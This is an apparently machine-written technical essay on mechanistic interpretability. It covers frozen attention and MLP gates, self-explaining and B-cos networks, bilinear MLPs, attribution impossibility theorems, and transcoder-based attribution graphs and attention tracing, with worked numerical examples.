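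These were small image classifiers, and transformers may differ. Evidence on attention points partly the other way. You et al. cite earlier work in which transformers performed surprisingly well when fixed patterns that don't depend on the text replaced the learned attention weights. If the weights barely depend on the text, freezing them loses little. A direct test for language models would take the attention weights and MLP gates from a trained model and retrain only the matrices that carry the signal. A comparison with gates from an untrained model would show how much of the model's ability depends on learned gates.

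### Coefficients that hold nearby

Some researchers build networks whose coefficients must do more than reproduce the output exactly. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) starts from the form $f(x) = \theta(x)\cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is a list of understandable features and $\theta(x)$ holds their coefficients. If the features are the inputs themselves, this form is the same as that of a frozen map.

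They point out that the form alone guarantees nothing, since a flexible enough $\theta$ can produce any function. So they add a condition of local stability. Around each input $x_0$ there must be some neighborhood in which

$$\|\theta(x)-\theta(x_0)\| \le L\,\|h(x)-h(x_0)\|$$

for some constant $L$. The coefficients may change, but at most $L$ times as fast as the features do, so the condition is strict only when $L$ is small.

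During training, a penalty pushes the true gradient toward the gradient the network would have if the coefficients were constant. When the features are the inputs, the two gradients differ by exactly the gating terms, $J(x) - A(x)$. For the unit $\text{Swish}(2x_1)\cdot 3x_2$ with its Swish factor frozen, the difference at (1, 1) is (6.54, 0). The unit satisfies the condition near that input with an $L$ of about 6.6, but the large difference would make the penalty large. If the penalty reached zero, the frozen coefficients would equal the true sensitivities.

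The condition covers the coefficients but not the features they multiply. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) showed that small changes to the input can alter the features enough to change a model's explanation considerably without changing its prediction. Token embeddings are fixed vectors, so this attack wouldn't work on a map from the embeddings. But standard language models are not trained with a penalty that keeps their gates stable, so there is no reason to expect $L$ to be small.

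### Coefficients that align with the input

B-cos networks use a different kind of training pressure. A B-cos unit multiplies an ordinary weighted sum by a power of the cosine between the weights and the input. For a weight vector $w$ of length one,

$$f(x) = |\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\; w\cdot x .$$

With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary linear unit. With a larger $B$, the unit responds strongly only when its weights point in nearly the same direction as the input. For the input (3, 4) with $B = 2$, the weights (0.6, 0.8) point in exactly the same direction, so the unit outputs the full weighted sum of 5. The weights (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6 with the input, so their weighted sum of 3 shrinks to 1.8.

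To produce a large output for the correct answer, a network therefore has to align its weights with the patterns in its inputs. The power of the cosine is a gate, and freezing it gives an exact matrix. After training, the rows of this matrix tend to resemble the parts of the input that the network used. *B-cos Networks* (2022) found that, on CIFAR-10, alignment increased notably as $B$ rose from 1 to 2.5. According to *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the idea to graph neural networks, one can rewrite a ReLU network in the same form, but its weights generally don't have this interpretation.

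B-cos units are homogeneous of degree one, since the cosine doesn't change when the input is scaled. By Euler's theorem, the ordinary Jacobian therefore also rebuilds the output. For weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), the frozen row is (0.6, 0) and the true gradient is (0.984, −0.288). Multiplying either by the input gives the output, 1.8. So even in these networks more than one row rebuilds the output exactly, and the argument for choosing the frozen one depends on the alignment.

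*B-cos LM* (2025) brought the method to language models. It removes the biases from a pretrained model, converts its layers to B-cos units and fine-tunes it for a task. A token's score is its embedding times the corresponding row of the combined matrix. In the paper's automatic and human evaluations, these scores were more faithful and easier to understand than scores from methods applied to ordinary models, and accuracy stayed about the same.

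This is the best evidence that frozen coefficients can be informative in a language model, but the model had extra training to make them so, and the scores explain that converted model, not the original. Alignment also doesn't recover the credit lost by freezing the gates, because attention still multiplies values by weights that the map holds constant.

### Bilinear MLPs

Another way out is to give up dividing the credit for a product. A bilinear MLP removes the Swish from a gated MLP and keeps only the multiplication:

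$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx).$$

Each output is then a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates. The weights form a three-way table, or third-order tensor, that is the same for every input, so nothing needs to be frozen.

The Swish-free version of the example is $(2x_1)(3x_2) = 6x_1x_2$. We can write it with a symmetric matrix as

$$6x_1x_2 = x^\top\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix}x = \tfrac32(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac32(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

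The second form comes from the matrix's eigenvectors. The output grows when the inputs have the same sign and falls when they have opposite signs. This description holds for all inputs and covers both factors.

It also gives the equal split a better justification. At (1, 1), multiplying the symmetric matrix by the input gives coefficients of (3, 3), which are exactly half the true gradient. For a bilinear unit, the equal split is the only one of the three rules whose coefficients are proportional to the true gradient. They are no longer proportional when the Swish is restored, because the true gradient is then (6.54, 5.285).

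In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues applied this analysis to toy tasks, image classifiers and small language models. A few eigenvectors accounted for much of what a unit or output did, and many of them were interpretable. The researchers could design misleading images from the weights alone, and they report that bilinear MLPs perform competitively with ordinary ones. The earlier *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) found that weight decay and noise during training made the eigenvectors easier to interpret, though this was judged by eye.

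The fixed description applies to one layer at a time. With embeddings of 3,072 entries, a single layer's table would have about 29 billion numbers if written out in full. Stacking layers makes the description even larger, because two bilinear layers involve products of four inputs and three involve products of eight. Attention and normalization would still need separate treatment. Llama, Qwen and Gemma all have a Swish or GELU in their MLPs, so the method can't describe them exactly unless they are retrained.

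### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what can be learned from methods that divide a model's output among its inputs and are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs.

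The central theorem assumes a class of models flexible enough to include simple piecewise linear functions. For any score an input might receive, and any way the output might respond to a slight change in that input, the class contains a model with both. An input can therefore score 5 whether slightly increasing it raises the output, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

It follows that nobody can reliably infer the response from the score. Suppose that someone uses the scores to decide whether an output rises or falls with an input. Let the specificity be the worst-case chance of recognizing a rising output and the sensitivity the worst-case chance of recognizing a falling one. Then

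$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

and tossing a coin already reaches 1.

Frozen maps don't meet the conditions of this theorem:

- **Completeness.** In a bias-free transformer, all-zero embeddings give an output of zero, so the frozen contributions are complete for that one baseline. The definition requires completeness for every baseline, and a frozen map has no baseline to choose.
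- **Linearity.** Frozen scores depend on how a network computes a function, not only on the function. Take $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ at (1, 2). A linear method has to give each input the score for its own square, which is 1 and 4 with a zero baseline. A network could instead compute $(x_1+x_2)(x_1+x_2) - 2x_1x_2$. Freezing one factor of each product, with $x_2$ as the gate in the last one, gives −1 and 6.
- **Flexibility.** Bias-free ReLU networks are homogeneous, so they can't represent all the functions that the proof uses. This matters because their frozen coefficients are the ordinary gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient does detect whether an output is sensitive to an input, as long as the changes are small enough.

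For gated units, though, the same conclusion has a much shorter proof. The first and third units in the earlier table have identical frozen maps, but the first unit's output rises with $x_1$ and the third's falls. Any procedure that uses only the frozen map must output "rising" with the same probability $p$ for both, so it is right about the first unit with probability $p$ and about the third with probability $1-p$. The two add up to 1, as in the theorem. Frozen maps therefore have the weakness that the theorems describe, even though the theorems don't formally apply.

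These are worst-case results, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing, both at telling whether to raise or lower an input and at telling whether the output depended on it. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on the simple tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. They recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs instead. They didn't test frozen maps or language models, so how often frozen coefficients mislead in practice still has to be measured.

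*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on equally good models ranking the same inputs differently. A frozen map describes one fixed model, so this result doesn't count against it. The result would matter if someone used one model's map to draw conclusions about language in general.

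### Following the computation graph

Defenders of freezing can argue that the choice is far from arbitrary, because the frozen map contains all the weight matrices on the signal path, in the order the model applies them. The rank-one matrix is built from only $x$ and $y$. The extra structure is useful if someone alters a value matrix in layer 10, for example, because the frozen map shows where the change enters the product, while a matrix fitted to the input and output does not.

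But the computation graph only narrows the choice. It shows that two quantities are multiplied, but not which one is the gate. All three rules for the gated unit follow the graph and use the model's own weights. Golden's rule is simpler than the opposite rule because it freezes a single factor rather than a factor and a sigmoid. That is a reasonable tiebreaker, but it isn't evidence that $x_2$ mattered more than $x_1$.

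Predictions for other inputs could be such evidence, and the example shows what to expect.

| Input | True output | Swish factor frozen | Other factor and sigmoid frozen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.1) | 5.81 | 5.81 | 5.28 | 5.55 |
| (1.1, 1) | 5.94 | 5.28 | 5.81 | 5.55 |
| (1.1, 1.1) | 6.54 | 5.81 | 5.81 | 5.81 |

Each of the first two rules works well when only the input it credits changes. When both inputs grow, all three rules make the same prediction, which is much too low because the factors multiply each other's growth. Comparing the rules this way on real prompts, or by intervening on a model's internal units, would be a better basis for choosing one than the reconstruction error.

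### Discrete prompts

Golden points out that no prompt contains a vector a short distance from a real embedding. This weakens some of the objections, such as the one about local stability, which concerns tiny changes to embeddings that no user can make. A model's coefficients could be very sensitive to such changes without misleading anyone about actual prompts.

This defense doesn't remove the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their proof also works for discrete inputs, provided each input can take more than a few values. Each position in a Llama 3 prompt can hold any of about 128,000 tokens, so an eight-token prompt has roughly a million neighbors that differ from it in one token. These are the prompts someone would want to compare it with. Replacing a token is also a large step that changes many gates at once.

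The defense also applies only to the embeddings. In the middle layers, the vector at the position of "bridge" depends on every earlier token, so different prompts can produce vectors close together. Golden computes frozen maps that start from these layers as well, and for those maps, the model may well encounter nearby inputs.

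## Frozen gates in circuit tracing

Frozen gates are also a standard tool in circuit tracing, which tries to find the steps by which a model turns a prompt into an output. Circuit tracing divides a model into units smaller than layers. Researchers can then change one unit and check whether the others respond as the linear description predicts.

### What an attention head moves and where it attends

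As Elhage and colleagues showed, freezing the attention weights of a transformer without MLPs or normalization makes its word scores linear in the tokens. With one layer, the scores at the last position are

$$W_UW_E\,t_n + \sum_h\sum_{j\le n} a^h_{n,j}\,W_UW_{OV}^hW_E\,t_j .$$

Here $t_j$ is a vector with a 1 in the entry for token $j$ and zeros elsewhere, $W_E$ turns it into an embedding, and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The first term is the direct path along the residual stream, and each head $h$ adds another path. The weight $a^h_{n,j}$ comes from the query and key matrices and determines how much the head attends to token $j$. The product $W_UW_{OV}^hW_E$ is the same for every prompt and determines how attending to a token changes the scores.

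The separation explains a kind of mistake in one-layer models. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". This helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But what the head moves from "keep" doesn't depend on the current word, so it also raises the scores of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such mistakes.

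A two-layer model also has paths through two heads in a row. To measure how much these paths mattered, the researchers reran a small model with recorded attention weights and kept each head from receiving the outputs of the others. The predictions became only slightly worse. But freezing attention had removed the most important interaction between the layers, in which a first-layer head changed where second-layer heads attended. A later correction to the paper added more interactions between heads but left this one in place.

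Elhage and colleagues could not extend the method to MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, because of the GELU activation. Secant slopes give an MLP an exact frozen matrix, but that matrix would still have been hard to interpret. The MLP has a separate gate for each of its thousands of neurons, and many of those neurons respond to several unrelated things. A frozen attention head is simpler because it applies the same $W_{OV}$ to every prompt, scaled by one number for each pair of positions.

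### Transcoders in place of MLPs

Another way to handle the MLPs is to replace them. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train a wider network, called a transcoder, to produce an MLP's output from its input with only a few units active at a time. Each unit, called a feature, has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

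The direct effect of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ along the residual stream is $a_s\,(e_t\cdot d_s)$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is its decoder vector, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. Only $a_s$ depends on the prompt. Transcoders trained for models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters had features at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as those of sparse autoencoders.

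Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a variant called the cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

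When the largest transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. The test left out easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that changes half of these predictions is too inaccurate to stand in for the model.

Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement exact for each prompt by adding a constant error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's output. They also freeze the attention weights and normalization denominators. On that prompt, the corrected model then has the same internal vectors and output as the original.

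### One edge as an activation times a frozen path

Ameisen and colleagues draw the corrected model as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the likely output tokens. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} e_t^{\top} P_{\ell\to t}\, d_s^{\,\ell},$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what the feature writes at layer $\ell$, and $P_{\ell\to t}$ is the frozen map from there to the place where $t$ reads. This map adds up all the routes through attention heads and the residual stream. It leaves out routes through MLPs, because the features already account for the MLPs' outputs. In software, the researchers detach the attention weights, the normalization denominators and the whole output of each MLP, and then differentiate.

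Suppose feature $s$ is active at token 1 with activation 2 and writes in the direction (1, 0). A later head divides this vector by a frozen denominator of 2, which gives (0.5, 0). Its $W_{OV}$ sends (1, 0) to (0, 1.5), so the vector becomes (0, 0.75). An attention weight of 0.6 reduces it to (0, 0.45) at token 2. If feature $t$ has the encoder vector (0, 1), it receives 0.45 for each unit of $s$'s activation, so the edge from $s$ to $t$ has a weight of 2 × 0.45 = 0.9.

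Because everything between the features is linear, the edges into $t$ add up to its pre-activation $h_t$, the value that goes into its activation function:

$$h_t = \sum_{\text{features}} A_{s\to t} + \sum_{\text{embeddings}} A_{s\to t} + \sum_{\text{errors}} A_{s\to t} + c_t .$$

Ameisen and colleagues state this rule without the last term, $c_t$, which is needed if the transcoder, attention values or normalization layers have biases. Elhage and colleagues note that a bias is equivalent to a weight on an input that always equals 1, so $c_t$ can also be drawn as an edge from an extra node.

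Suppose the edge from $s$ contributes 0.9 to $t$, the embeddings 0.5, the error terms −0.2 and the biases −0.1. The pre-activation is then 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The features use JumpReLU, which returns its input above a learned threshold and zero below it, so with a threshold of 1, feature $t$ has an activation of 1.1. Removing $s$ lowers the pre-activation by 0.9 to 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 1.1 to zero. The sum rule therefore describes a feature's pre-activation, and the threshold can make the activation change by more than the pre-activation does.

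The negative edges are also part of the sum. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to image models, for example to examine whether a feature for fire contributes to recognizing an icon as "angry", but it traces only the positive edges backward. In the example above, the positive edges add up to 1.4, so a graph with only those edges does not account for the value of 1.1.

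### Attribution graphs compared with whole-model maps

Golden's map and an attribution graph freeze attention and normalization in the same way. They differ mainly in the MLPs.

| | Golden's frozen map | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs | The model's own weights, with frozen gates | Transcoder features |
| Units | Token embeddings and the output, or whole layers | Features, token embeddings and output tokens |
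| Source of exactness in the MLPs | Secant slopes, or one frozen factor of each product | Error terms |
| Extra training | None | A transcoder for each model |
| Main testable prediction | How much each token or layer contributes | Which features change when another one changes |

The error terms guarantee an exact match however bad the transcoder is. A transcoder with no features would leave the MLPs' entire outputs in the error terms. The graph would still reproduce the model's output, but it would explain nothing about the MLPs.

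However, the graph does show some of its gaps. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the influence on the output traces back to the token embeddings and how much starts in error terms. On one sample prompt, the share from the embeddings was 61% with a cross-layer transcoder and 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer. Golden's map has no comparable figure. It leaves the gate values unexplained, and these are already multiplied into the coefficients.

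The graphs also share the problem that many different matrices rebuild the same output. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph with one transcoder per layer contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduces to features in layer 1. Both graphs are exact, but the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph can't show. If these features reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism.

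An attribution graph makes predictions that can distinguish between such accounts. If feature A excites B, and B excites C, then suppressing A should weaken both B and C. Golden's singular vectors are also candidates for intermediate units, but nobody has tested them this way.

### Interventions on features

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the approximate size of the answer and for its last digit. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place but kept the tens digit. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92.

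The result supports the claim that there are two separate paths, but it does not show precisely how either one works. The interventions were also coarse. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers set them to the negative of their usual values or even further below zero. They usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

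In a more systematic test, the researchers removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the resulting changes in later features with the influence that the graph predicted over all paths. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Total influence also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its direct edge or activation did.

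Part of this agreement follows from the design of the tests. They kept attention fixed, and the researchers acknowledge that direct edges are then "nearly forced to be confirmed", since the intervention repeats almost the same linear calculation. Effects that pass through other features are the real test, but a single correlation combines them with the direct effects.

Another test made the same change to the original model and to the corrected replacement, and compared the resulting changes in their internal vectors. One layer later, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. With each further layer, the direction of the replacement's changes became gradually less accurate, and their size could become badly wrong.

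Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLPs more accurately, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the changes caused by interventions and clearly worse at predicting their size. This is some of the most direct evidence that better reconstruction does not guarantee better predictions about interventions.

The method failed on some prompts. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse. The graphs also omit inactive features by default. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and known names suppress them. If the model invents an answer because these features were wrongly suppressed, the default graph does not show the cause.

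### What frozen attention hides

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". The edge is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model copied that word and not another.

Elhage and colleagues had already explained this kind of copying in small models. One head adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "Sally" records that "Aunt" came before it. In a later layer, another head's query at the second "Aunt" matches this record, so that head attends to "Sally" and copies it. They call this later head an induction head, and found that induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model can't have memorized.

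The first "Aunt" affects the prediction through a key, so freezing the attention weights removes its credit for the match, just as the moneybag lost its credit in the LSTM. The ordinary Jacobian doesn't always restore that credit, because attention's gating terms nearly vanish when a head puts almost all its weight on one token. Elhage and colleagues point out that the gradient can then also give the first "Aunt" little credit, even though replacing it with another word could change the prediction.

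Multiple-choice questions show a more serious gap. Asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the question but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless". They chose mostly case studies in which attention was not central, so the successes probably overstate how well the method works on an average prompt.

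### Tracing attention scores to features

Attention scores can be divided up too. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the vectors at the query and key positions as sums of features, a bias and an error. With frozen normalization, the score before the softmax is, apart from a fixed scale,

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK}\Big(\sum_j a'_j v'_j + b' + \varepsilon'\Big).$$

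Multiplying this out gives one term for each pair of features, $a_i a'_j\,v_i^\top W_{QK}v'_j$, plus terms that contain a bias or an error. If the two activations are 2 and 3 and $v_i^\top W_{QK}v'_j$ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. As in a bilinear MLP, this contribution is attributed to the pair, so nobody has to decide which factor is the gate.

The researchers also needed to know which heads carry each edge. The number of possible routes through heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so the researchers used sparse autoencoder features at every layer to make each edge cross only one layer. This meant giving up the linear edges through MLPs that transcoders provide, and the graph's edges through MLPs may apply only to the prompt being traced.

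For "Aunt Sally", the scores came from two kinds of match, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the keys of roughly 3 to 10% of the heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. With the attention of all the other heads frozen, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate for the ones that stop attending. Tests with frozen attention can't detect this compensation and may overstate how much a single head matters.

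In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to features that mark a correct answer. The researchers weakened these features on option B and added them to A or C, and the model's answers supported the proposed mechanism. In another case, Haiku had to give the opposite of "petit" in French. Suppressing the query features for opposites made it predict synonyms such as "faible".

These methods explain attention scores, but a position's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. A position that scores 4.5 gets 95% of the attention if the only other position scores 1.5, but 50% if the other also scores 4.5, even though the terms behind the first position's score are the same in both cases. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that kept attention away from another position.

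Other researchers look for small subspaces instead of individual features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals from earlier components that cause a head to attend to a particular token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds low-rank parts of the query-key space for semantic categories and for binding, which links items that belong together. The method divides each attention score among these parts and measures how much they leave unexplained. Reporting this remainder makes the result easier to judge than an exact sum with no record of what is missing.

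### The cost of freezing normalization

Frozen normalization gives the wrong answer whenever an intervention changes the denominator. In the earlier RMSNorm example, one token contributed (3, 0) and another (0, 4), and the output was (0.85, 1.13). If we delete the second contribution, the predicted output with the frozen denominator is (0.85, 0). In the actual computation, the denominator shrinks, so the output is (1.41, 0). The prediction has the right direction but is 40% too small.

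Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this kind of error is why their replacement model got the direction of changes partly right but their size so wrong. Their results fit this explanation but don't separate this error from those the transcoders introduced. A cleaner test is to retrain a model to run without LayerNorm and compare its attributions with the effects of deleting components. The model would then have no nonlinear step between the last layer and the word scores, so a component's direct contribution to a score would equal the effect of removing that contribution. Errors from attention and the MLPs would remain. Retraining may also change how the model uses its components, so the result might not apply to the original model.

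Wang takes a different approach in the communication map, which charts the possible connections inside a transformer from its weights alone. Wang merges LayerNorm's fixed linear steps into the matrices that read from the residual stream and turns its added constants into biases. This leaves one number per position for each LayerNorm, the inverse of the standard deviation.

That number scales all of a component's inputs at a position equally, so the weights alone can rank its connections to earlier components. They can't give the strength of a path through several layers, because the numbers along the path multiply. If the standard deviations at two successive steps are both half as large on another prompt, a path through them becomes four times as strong.

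For a component that writes with matrix $W$ and a later one that reads with matrix $R$, Wang measures the connection by

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For randomly oriented matrices, $C^2$ averages exactly $1/d$ in a residual stream with $d$ dimensions. In seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, 70 to 89% of the pairs of attention heads were more than two standard deviations above or below this level. At random initialization, nearly all pairs were close to it, so training produced the pattern.

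The communication map also covers connections through queries and keys, which a frozen map does not. Wang used it to divide the heads of GPT-2 small into groups, without running the model on any text. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads. Replacing the outputs of the whole group with their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated sequences. For random groups with the same number of heads in each layer, the median was 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so the group also contained other heads that contribute to copying.

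Wang stresses that the map shows potential connections, not the ones a given prompt uses. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the map can identify heads that are wired to work together, but getting the attention weights that connect the second "Aunt" to "Sally" requires running the model.
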